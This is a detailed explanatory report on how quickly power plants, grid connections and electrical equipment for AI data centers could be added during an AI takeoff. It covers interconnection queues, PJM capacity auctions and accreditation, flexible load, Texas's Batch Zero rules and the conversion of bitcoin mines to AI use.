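# How Fast Power and Electrical Equipment for AI Data Centers Can Be Built During a Takeoff

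## What must be built, how much a takeoff would need, and by when

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI. That work runs on specialized chips in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. The power plants, lines and transformers that supply these data centers take months to years to build, which limits how quickly the stock of working AI chips could grow during a takeoff. People disagree widely about how tight that limit is.

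### From the generator to the chip

Most electricity comes from generators turned by a spinning shaft. In a gas-fired plant, burning fuel drives a turbine or the pistons of an engine, which turns the shaft, and the generator produces alternating current at roughly 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Solar panels, batteries and fuel cells produce direct current instead, which an inverter converts to alternating current.

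A transformer beside the plant then raises the voltage. Power equals voltage times current, and the energy a wire loses as heat grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at a higher voltage loses much less energy. One gigawatt needs about 1,700 amperes in each of a line's three conductors at 345,000 volts, a common level for long-distance lines, compared with about 1.2 million amperes at the 480 volts of a typical US industrial building.

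At the data-center campus, the line ends in a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage to between 13,000 and 35,000 volts and circuit breakers disconnect the site if something fails. Switchgear (cabinets of breakers, switches and controls) divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off a faulty branch before the damage spreads. Smaller transformers beside each hall lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that carries the load in an outage until backup generators start. Cables or metal bars take the power to the server racks, where power supplies convert it to direct current and regulators beside each chip reduce it to about one volt. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it need their own supply.

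A campus that generates its own power doesn't need the long-distance line, but it still needs most of the other equipment, plus spare generators in case some break down. Engineers call this generation "behind the meter" because it sits on the customer's side of the utility meter. Whether the site uses grid power or its own, a single missing part, such as a breaker, can delay the whole site and leave a finished hall full of chips earning nothing.

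### Power, energy and the length of a queue

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. That is enough for around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. Some forecasts count energy and others count power capacity, and the two can grow at different rates.

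A second distinction, between IT power and facility power, causes more trouble. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws, while facility power adds cooling and conversion losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence about a site. The choice of measure can change a ranking. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, led in IT power with about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW. With the default multipliers, Colossus 2 leads in facility power, with about 1,320 MW against New Carlisle's 1,240 MW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the graphics processors that do most of the AI work account for only about 40% of the power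 in these buildings.

Nameplate capacity is the most a power source can produce under rated conditions. A solar farm reaches it around noon but produces nothing at midnight, so grid planners assign each source a smaller accredited capacity for the hours when supply is tightest.

Uptime is the share of time that power is available. Engineers count it in nines. Two nines (99%) allow about 88 hours without power a year, three nines (99.9%) about nine hours, and five nines about five minutes. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a connection to a substation with one spare component gives three to four nines, and that backup generators and batteries have traditionally raised this to five. Some AI companies now accept fewer nines.

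Then there is the queue for equipment. Lead time runs from placing an order to delivery, and backlog is equipment that customers have firmly ordered and not yet received. As a rule of thumb:

waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

A new customer will wait about three years for turbines from a manufacturer that has 30 GW on order and produces 10 GW a year. If the manufacturer raises output by a quarter each year, the wait falls to about two and a half years. If new orders come in at 20 GW a year while output stays at 10, the wait grows by a year every year. These estimates assume that all buyers wait their turn, but some pay early for a slot reservation, a claim on a future place in the factory's schedule, and others buy equipment from failed projects.

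### How much power, and by when

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The largest site now has about 1 GW of IT power, and that record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch believes its estimate for a given site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

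The most aggressive detailed forecast for the United States comes from Ontiveros and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to this industry. They expect 21 GW of new data-center capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If yearly additions grew at a steady rate between those years, they would rise about 41% a year and total roughly 236 GW from 2026 through 2030.

If computing kept growing as it has, AI developers would need about 2.4 times as much power each year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an Epoch estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Chips also do about 40% more computing per watt each year, and dividing 3.3 by 1.4 gives the 2.4 figure for power. Growth at the largest single sites has been similar. Record computing capacity at one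 site has doubled every seven months by Epoch AI's count, or 3.3 times a year, while record power has grown 2.3 times a year. This agreement is some reassurance, though both series come from the same group and share many inputs.

Starting from 30 GW, the trend leads here:

| End of year | AI power worldwide if the trend held | Added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 71 GW | 41 GW |
| 2027 | 167 GW | 96 GW |
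| 2028 | 393 GW | 226 GW |
| 2029 | 930 GW | 530 GW |
| 2030 | 2,180 GW | 1,260 GW |

Based on the 90% interval alone, the 2028 total could be from 215 to 750 GW. Even the low end is two and a half times Texas's record peak demand.

No forecaster who counts actual projects expects anything like the later rows. Modern Power Systems reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by data centers to double by 2030 and use by AI to triple. Tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts a little over 100 GW of new data-center capacity worldwide in five years, less than half of what SemiAnalysis expects in the United States alone.

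Some of the gap exists because the sources measure different things. The trend covers AI worldwide, SemiAnalysis covers every kind of data center in one country, and the IEA counts energy. But most of the gap is real. The trend began from a small base, and extending it assumes that money and equipment keep up. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that a data center with its own power plant now commonly costs more than $20 million per megawatt. At that price, the additions for 2028 would cost more than $4.5 trillion, excluding chips. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports Citigroup's projection that the big technology companies will spend about $2.8 trillion in total on AI infrastructure through 2029. Unless AI revenue grows enormously, additions will fall below the trend.

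Growth in the power capacity of the largest sites shows early signs of slowing. If the single-site record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW when it is finished in the second quarter of that year. The list covers only projects already under construction, so a bigger one could still appear, but it would have to start soon. The fastest builders go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

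The trend would require nearly 100 GW of new capacity in 2027, but SemiAnalysis does not expect the United States to add even 84 GW in a year until 2030. This suggests that a takeoff would put builders under pressure to reach the construction rate forecast for 2030 two or three years early, in campuses of a gigawatt or more.

### A takeoff could begin on existing power

A takeoff could still proceed before new power plants are built. If human or AI researchers found a training method that reached the same result with a tenth of the computing, the 30 GW of 2025 could do what would previously have taken 300 GW. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research much faster than it can build a data center. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).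 A takeoff that lasted a year would therefore rely almost entirely on capacity that was finished or well under way when it began.

More power would still be useful because researchers have to test new ideas, and large experiments use a lot of computing. If AI systems do the research, more chips would also let more AI systems work at once. And a company that moves its chips from serving customers to research gives up the income that pays for the next data center. Anthropic argued in 2025 that model capabilities keep growing predictably as the computing and energy for training grow, and estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

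Better software could raise or lower demand for power. It reduces the computing that each task needs, but it also makes each chip more productive, which gives owners a reason to run more chips. The second effect is probably larger as long as there is plenty of valuable work left for AI to do. How soon power matters then depends largely on how far AI research can get with more thinking but a fixed number of experiments. If it can get very far, power matters little in the first year of a takeoff, but if experiments are the limit, power matters almost from the start.

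### Why buyers pay for speed

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid campus with 1 GW of IT power typically costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models run on that gigawatt could bring in up to $100 billion a year, with gross margins above 90%. At $100 billion a year, less than three weeks of revenue would cover the price of the plant, so it would be clearly worth paying double for a plant that arrives a year sooner.

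The $100 billion figure may be too high. It assumes that the whole gigawatt serves paying customers at today's prices, but AI companies use much of their computing for training, which earns no direct revenue. Three months earlier, Ontiveros and colleagues at the same firm wrote of tens of billions per gigawatt. Prices may also fall if everyone builds at once. But the argument holds even if revenue is much lower. A 90% margin on $100 billion implies running costs of about $10 billion a year. With the same costs and revenue of only $25 billion, a year's delay would forgo $15 billion, three times the price of the plant.

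So the delivery date matters much more to data center buyers than cost per kilowatt-hour, which most decisions about power plants have been based on. These buyers accept inefficient engines and expensive fuel if that gets them power sooner.

Developers don't always get the money they need, though, even when someone is willing to pay. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem for developers of off-grid sites. Lenders want a long-term customer, customers want a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer a credible schedule without first paying deposits on equipment. Companies rich enough to pay for everything themselves avoid this problem, which is one reason xAI (now SpaceXAI) could move so quickly at Colossus 2.

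### Is power the limit on AI growth?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing. A popular argument for this compares growth rates, which makes the current squeeze look worse than it is. Arshad reports that the insurance broker Howden found power to US data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, and grid capacity 2%. But data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth uses about one more percentage point of the grid a year, half of what the grid added. The squeeze comes later, as data centers' share compounds and other users also want new capacity.

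Ontiveros and colleagues make a stronger case. They estimate that the US grid adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on, after retirements and for all users, compared with 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone. In their model, spare capacity runs out by 2027. New gas plants won't make up the shortfall quickly, because lead times for gas turbines and their transformers have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. They also describe utilities that promise a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty.

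In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. A good deal of later evidence fits their view, much of it from SemiAnalysis. Ontiveros and colleagues argued there that the grid can't keep up, but they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data center capacity from 2028. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for such projects, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter alone. The grid may also have more spare capacity than it seems. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University study which found that US grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new demand with no new plants or lines, provided that the new users cut back in the few hours when supply is tightest.

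The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. One is mostly talking about the grid and the other about electricity from any source at a price AI companies will pay, so a person can consistently believe that the grid is failing and that AI will get its power anyway. Their main disagreement is over how much of the equipment on order will become working plants on time. The record on this is thin. Holbrook and colleagues expected only about 3 GW of US computing to be running on power from this equipment by the end of 2026, a small fraction of the orders. Permits, pipelines and a shortage of workers have already delayed some of the rest. Local politics may also matter more, since voters rejected data-center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Arshad.

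Other critics doubt the demand. They argue that growth in AI's electricity use will be limited and is very uncertain, and that hype is being used to justify unnecessary gas, coal and nuclear plants. If the data centers are never built, or can't pay their bills, other customers may have to cover the cost. Recent growth weakens the claim that demand will grow little. The capacity of large AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, according to satellite tracking in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But the critics are right that forecasts are unstable. According to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026), one research firm raised its projection for US data centers in 2035 by 83% between December 2025 and July 2026, to 194 GW. Requests to utilities are even less reliable. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing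 more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) classed 311 GW of data-center demand there as phantom.

### How much of 2026 is late?

If power were already holding AI back, data centers should be opening late. In February 2026 Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the projects due worldwide that year could face delays. Axios wrote that about 5 GW was under construction and as much as 11 GW showed no sign of construction. In April Bloomberg used Sightline's data in a story about the United States, and other outlets made stronger claims. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins 2026) is typical, with "canceled or delayed" in its headline. But Sightline's database listed only nine canceled projects at the time of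 the February report.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, again at SemiAnalysis, replied in June that the count was far too low. They concluded from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They also argued that most of the "delayed" capacity was never likely to open in 2026. For example, the developer of Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas, promised 300 MW for 2026, but images show no physical progress there. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own North American sites and by less than 5% for sites that developers lease out.

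They acknowledge that projects run late. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver its first 50 MW for the cloud company Nebius in four months and took ten or eleven, which is still fast. Oracle's campus in New Mexico faces a much longer delay. It switched from turbines to fuel cells because of air permits, then ran into trouble with its gas pipeline. Oracle had told investors to expect first power in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects it in 2029.

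Later reports add less support for Sightline's figure than they appear to. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a July estimate by the firm Currence that 30 to 50% of 2026 capacity would be late, with 16 GW scheduled, about 5 GW under construction and 11 GW merely announced. These numbers nearly match Sightline's from February, though five months of record construction should have changed them, so it is safer to treat the two estimates as one piece of evidence. A more independent estimate comes from the investment bank Jefferies, which found 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW scheduled for 2026 in the United States, The Register reported. That is again half, but of a much larger total, and the 12 GW under construction is about as much as Sightline thought the whole country had scheduled.

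All these firms except the bank sell such counts for a living, and SemiAnalysis has its own forecast to defend. The share of projects that are late is also weak evidence about power in particular, since weather, inexperience and late cooling equipment delay data centers too. The number of gigawatts switched on is a better test. SemiAnalysis has forecast about 21 GW in the United States for 2026, while Sightline's count implied closer to 5 GW unless construction sped up dramatically. The gap is large enough that a careful count in early 2027 should show which was nearer.

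## Getting a connection to the grid

A data center that wants grid power has to apply for a connection, and so does any new power plant that would supply it. In much of the United States a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market, while local utilities own the wires and deal with customers. PJM, the largest of these operators, covers an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina.

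### The queue for large users

A developer first asks the local utility for a number of megawatts at a particular site, with a schedule for how its power draw will rise, and pays a fee or deposit. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They then work out which upgrades the site needs and roughly what they will cost. If the developer wants to go ahead, it signs an agreement and puts up financial security. The utility then orders equipment, builds the upgrades and energizes the site (switches it on), usually in stages.

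The financial security that developers provide can be very large. Ontiveros and colleagues describe developers who post letters of credit, or promise to pay for power whether or not they use it, to fund the power plants that will serve them. In 2026, the data-center company Switch arranged a credit facility of several billion dollars for this purpose.

PJM keeps no queue for large users, so there are few good figures for the typical wait. Instead, utilities send it their forecasts of new large loads once a year, and PJM judges how likely each load is to appear, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) gives about two years for the studies alone. Construction comes after that, and Ontiveros and colleagues find that grid connection dates routinely slip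 toward 2030. A developer who applied in 2026 for a one-gigawatt connection that needs new high-voltage equipment can probably expect to wait three to five years, or less if a nearby substation has spare capacity.

Many requests disappear before anyone signs an agreement, because filing one costs little and a developer can ask several utilities about the same project. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that data centers seeking connections in Texas totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025. Six months later, requests from all large users, not just data centers, totaled 410 GW, a faster increase than plans for real buildings can explain.

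### The queue for power plants

A power plant's developer applies to the grid operator, pays a deposit and waits for a system impact study, which estimates the cost of upgrades to the wider network. A second study then works out how to connect the plant to the grid and gives another price. Developers who accept it sign an interconnection agreement, and construction starts. Since 2000, developers have withdrawn 72% of all requests. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the system impact study stage, Works in Progress reports.

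Each withdrawal can disrupt the projects behind it in the queue. If a plant that was going to pay for a new line drops out, engineers have to redo the studies of later projects without that line. One restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Most operators now study projects in clusters, where projects share the cost of big upgrades and a single withdrawal causes less disruption.

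The median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Connection agreements signed in 2023 had taken a median of 34 months to reach, and plants still had a long wait after signing. The grid operator PJM has since rebuilt its process. PJM (2026) expects a new study cycle that opened in April 2026 to take one to two years, and in June federal regulators approved a track of about ten months for selected plants. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing a cycle would delay its 750 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months, according to *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (Howland, 2026).

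Even projects with a signed connection agreement often don't get built. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and hold a signed or offered agreement, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). But since 2020, developers have terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas. Permitting caused 29% of the changes to construction milestones since 2023, and Ontiveros and colleagues attribute 23% to supply chains.

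PJM concludes that its queue is no longer the bottleneck. It has an interest in saying so, but the 24 GW did fail after PJM had finished its part. The old queue also contributed to today's shortage, since most plants able to run by June 2027 had applied between 2015 and 2021. By the time a developer got an agreement, costs and interest rates could have changed substantially.

### Why a megawatt of solar counts for less than a megawatt of gas

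Planners express accredited capacity as a percentage of nameplate capacity. To set the percentage for one kind of source, PJM simulates many possible years and measures how much unmet demand would fall if it added a little more of that source. It compares this with the reduction from adding the same amount of a perfectly reliable source. A source that reduces unmet demand 60% as much gets a rating of 60%.

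The ratings below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2026/2027 Base Residual Auction* and *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. Each delivery year runs from June to May. Combined-cycle plants are gas plants that also make power from their exhaust heat.

| Source | 2026/27 | 2028/29 | 2030/31 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
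| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 78% | 73% | 75% |
| Ten-hour battery | 78% | 78% | 66% | 47% |
| Four-hour battery | 57% | 59% | 42% | 19% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 13% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

Solar becomes less valuable as more of it is built because all the panels in a region produce at about the same time. Once midday is well supplied, the hours when shortages are most likely move to the evening, when more panels don't help. Texas prices show the same effect. Between 2020 and 2025, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour. In PJM, adding solar already does little to prevent shortages because most of the risk is in winter, when demand peaks around dawn.

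Four-hour batteries can cover short power shortages, but once the grid has enough of them, the only shortages left are those that outlast the batteries. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) describes a simulated cold spell in which batteries run down on the first day, can't recharge overnight because demand stays too high, and start the second day empty. PJM forecasts a sharp fall in the batteries' reliability rating, but its ratings are binding only through 2029/30, and the later ones depend on a vendor's guess about which plants will open and close.

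The queue is much smaller when projects are counted at these percentages. One group that PJM is now studying totals 29.8 GW, including 11.6 GW of solar and 6.4 GW of storage. At the 2029/30 ratings, and assuming four-hour storage, the group would count as roughly 11 to 13 GW.

### How much spare capacity is left

The calculation for a region is:

spare capacity = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserve

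PJM buys supply in advance through a capacity auction, which pays plants to be available. For 2027/2028 it forecast a peak of 164,579 MW and wanted 20% more installed capacity than that, or about 197,500 MW. An average installed megawatt in the region has an accredited value of 0.772 MW, so Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, gives the requirement as 152,400 accredited MW, with peak and reserve both included. (This is less than the peak itself because the ratings reflect the worst winter hours, when plants do worse than on an ordinary summer peak day.) PJM secured 145,777 MW. After a credit of 107 MW for customers who cut their use when prices rise, the result is:

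145,777 − 152,293 ≈ −6,500 MW

PJM therefore had no spare capacity and was about 4% short of its requirement. It would run with an installed reserve of about 15% instead of 20%, which would not necessarily cause blackouts. PJM partly blames a cap on auction prices, but offers above the cap came to only 810 MW, an eighth of the gap. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) records another shortfall in the next auction, of 6,831 MW, with only 525 MW of new or expanded generation at the highest price the rules allowed.

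Ontiveros and colleagues estimate new accredited capacity for the whole country at barely 15 GW a year, using a model that tracks 40,000 generators. They expect solar and batteries to each add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year, and gas to add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027. The total accredited capacity added could pass 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis sells this model and uses its own ratings, but PJM's 525 MW gives no reason to think the estimate is too low.

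The demand forecast is the weakest number in the calculation. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW to fill the gap. After utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts quoted in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If they are right, much of the shortage came from data centers that nobody was about to build. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor have asked PJM to delay the auction planned for December 2026 until it removes data centers from the forecast.

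### Using less at the peak

Grids are built to meet demand in a few very hot or very cold hours and have spare capacity in most other hours. Under a flexible connection, a data center gets power sooner by agreeing to cut its draw from the grid in those peak hours. It can do this by pausing computing, running its own generators or discharging batteries.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Tyler Norris and three colleagues, estimates that US grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new load if the new users cut back when demand is high. The study used nine years of hourly demand for 22 regions with about 95% of US peak demand. It added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total would have passed the region's past seasonal peak. The grids could take 76 GW if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave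 up 1%. In the 0.5% case, cutbacks would occur in about 177 hours a year, last around two hours at a time, and mostly be partial.

This is well worth it for an AI company. Even if a gigawatt earns only $25 billion a year, losing 0.5% of that costs $125 million, while a year's delay costs many billions.

Deliberate trials of data centers cutting their grid use have been small. In May 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and a Phoenix utility, cut the power use of a cluster of 256 graphics processors by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. A cluster of that size draws a few hundred kilowatts. A much larger cut happened by accident on July 22, 2026, when data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on a transmission line. The sudden drop in demand disturbed voltage and frequency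 across the eastern grid, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Data centers can therefore take gigawatts of demand off the grid, but grid operators need them to do it gradually and on request.

The Duke estimate leaves out transmission limits, so a region might have enough generation while the line to a particular campus is full. It also assumes the grid can still meet its old peak, which is doubtful in a region that already lacks reserves. Two-hour cutbacks are too short for the winter emergencies that worry PJM, which can last for days. Partly for this reason, PJM's rating for customers who reduce demand on request falls from 91% in 2028/29 to 75% in 2042/43. New load would also fill the quiet months when plants now shut down for maintenance.

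Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could make tens of gigawatts available but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow this. PJM wants better evidence from data centers of how flexible they are. The 98 GW is best treated as a rough ceiling on what existing plants could support, since a good part of it would still need new lines or substations.

### Texas's Batch Zero and a partial connection

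ERCOT, which runs the grid that carries about 90% of Texas's electricity, has added partial connections to its rules. Under a process called Batch Zero, it studies large users together and limits how much power each may draw from the grid. ERCOT's board approved the rules on June 1, 2026, effective July 11.

A campus that builds its own generators can connect more load than the lines could support if it never draws more from the grid than its limit. A campus without generators can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use when lines are overloaded, until new lines make that unnecessary. ERCOT says that the limited connection is no faster to obtain than an ordinary one, but it allows more of the site to run before the upgrades are finished. Data centers that connect to an existing power plant face a separate state review, because they take away supply that other customers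 were using.

Suppose a campus needs 1,000 MW, plans to install twelve 100 MW generators, and may import up to 250 MW from the grid. It can run 250 MW of load before any generator arrives, and it reaches full power with the eighth, because 800 MW of generation plus 250 MW of imports makes 1,050 MW. An off-grid campus would need ten generators to reach full power. With all twelve installed, the grid-connected campus can lose four and still run at full power, while an off-grid campus could lose only two.

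If each unit works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the off-grid campus is short of full power for about 170 hours a year. A campus that can reliably import 250 MW from the grid is short for under two hours. Real plants would do worse, since a single pipeline failure can stop all twelve units and leave the grid-connected campus with only 250 MW.

The limit also restricts daily operation. If the campus is importing 200 MW when a 100 MW unit fails, its imports jump to 300 MW, and it must shed 50 MW of computing almost at once. The campus can avoid this by keeping normal imports below 150 MW. If ERCOT cuts imports to zero in an emergency, the campus needs ten working units.

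Grid planners also benefit from lower peak demand because they need less accredited capacity. PJM calculates that for 2027/2028, an extra 1,000 MW of peak demand requires 926 MW of accredited capacity, while an extra 250 MW requires about 232 MW.

### Federal rules

Connecting a data center to the grid involves both the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, and the states, which regulate sales to customers. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary started a FERC rulemaking on connecting large users faster (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026). In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. ERCOT is not among the six (FERC, 2026), as most of its business lies outside federal authority. The orders themselves changed no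 rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

PJM had already asked FERC to approve a plan that would have let data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to be cut off first when power ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). But FERC does not object to flexible service in general, and it has approved a version for SPP, the grid operator for the central plains (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*).

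PJM filed a new proposal on November 16 to study large users and power plants together in one year instead of two, require money and proof of readiness earlier, and offer interim service while upgrades are under construction. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, so the first one-year study could hardly finish before spring 2028. Miller (2026), writing for a group of corporate power buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow everyone down. A joint study makes engineering sense because a power plant near a data center can remove the need for a new line. But data centers could face restudies whenever a power plant drops out, which happens often.

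### Telling a firm date from a hopeful one

Equipment is often the reason a utility moves a promised connection date from, say, 2027 to 2029. The utility may not order the site's large transformer and high-voltage breakers until the customer signs, and the transformer can take three years to arrive. Upgrades elsewhere on the grid can also be delayed. According to PJM's July 2026 auction report, late transmission projects significantly affected how much power several of its zones, including Virginia's data-center region, could import.

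Checking equipment orders rules out many unrealistic connection dates. The earliest a connection can open is the order date of the component with the longest lead time, plus that lead time, plus a few months for installation and testing. If nobody has ordered the transformer by December 2026 and the wait is three years, a 2028 date is impossible unless the utility has a spare.

| Document | What it establishes | What can still move the date |
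|---|---|---|
| Letter saying the utility is willing to serve the site | The utility has no objection in principle | Everything |
| Place in a study batch or a utility's forecast | Someone will study the request, or has counted it | Study results, other projects, rule changes |
| Completed study with a list of upgrades | What needs building and its rough cost | Restudies, permits, equipment |
| Signed agreement with a schedule in megawatts and posted security | Both sides have committed | Permits, equipment, construction |
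| Equipment orders with delivery dates, plus permits and land for the line | The utility can build | Late deliveries, labor, weather, testing |

Many signed grid connection agreements give the energization date only as an estimate and set no penalty for missing it. A buyer should ask for a penalty and for a written statement of how many megawatts the site can draw before each upgrade is finished.

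## Reusing bitcoin mines, smelters and retired power plants

A buyer can avoid much of the wait for a new grid connection by taking over an existing one. Bitcoin mines, aluminum smelters and coal plants all have high-capacity power lines, and AI companies will pay far more to use them than most owners can earn from their old business.

A good site has an energized substation, a contract for hundreds of megawatts, plenty of land and zoning for heavy industry. A former gas plant also has a pipeline, and sometimes permits that a new owner can use. The buildings are much less useful. A typical bitcoin mine is a row of sheds in which fans blow outside air over thousands of small computers. AI servers need liquid cooling and a strong floor, because a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors draws about 132 kW and weighs more than a tonne. Few mines have the fiber that an AI company needs, because mining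 sends little data.

Most mines also lack backup power, because a miner loses little by shutting down for a few hours and can often get paid for it. Riot Platforms, a listed miner with two large Texas sites, earned $21 million in credits for cutting its power use in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some AI tenants now accept sites without backup power. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Cipher, another miner, has deferred or skipped backup generators at the Black Pearl site it leases to Amazon. Generators would add about $1 million per megawatt to the cost of a site.

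### Converting a bitcoin mine

Crews usually convert one building at a time. They remove the mining machines, strengthen or replace the floor, and install switchgear, transformers, batteries, cooling pipes and fiber. The tenant then brings in its racks, and the first hall can generate revenue while crews work on the next.

Core Scientific's bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, is one of the best-documented cases. The cloud company CoreWeave rents it, probably for OpenAI's use. The Real Deal (2024) reported that Core Scientific agreed to pay the city $5 million and expanded the site by 43 acres. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* uses satellite images and company disclosures to date the construction. Work began in November 2024. The first 8 MW of IT power was running after seven months, 67 MW after 14 months and all 262 MW after 20 months, in July 2026. That was about six months later than Core Scientific's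 planned completion date of December 2025, which is listed in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024).

The same filing gave a cost of $635 million, or $2.4 million per megawatt, but that was an early estimate and may leave out much of the equipment. Another building, due in May 2027, has a budget of $110 million for about 20 MW, or $5.5 million per megawatt. Both figures are small compared with the price of the chips, which make up most of Epoch's $9.9 billion cost estimate for the campus.

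Twenty months is no faster than building on empty land, but Core Scientific avoided a wait of several years for a large new grid connection.

Riot did a smaller conversion at its Rockdale site, refitting part of an existing building for the chip designer AMD. The first 25 MW had a budget of $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt, according to Blockspace. Riot finished it on time and on budget in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*. Another 25 MW should cost less, at $3.3 million per megawatt, because the first phase had already prepared the building. Riot announced this second phase by April 2026 and scheduled 10 MW for November 2026 and the other 15 MW for May 2027, about seven and 13 months later. These costs exclude equipment that AMD pays Riot separately to install, a business that brought in $32 million in one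 quarter.

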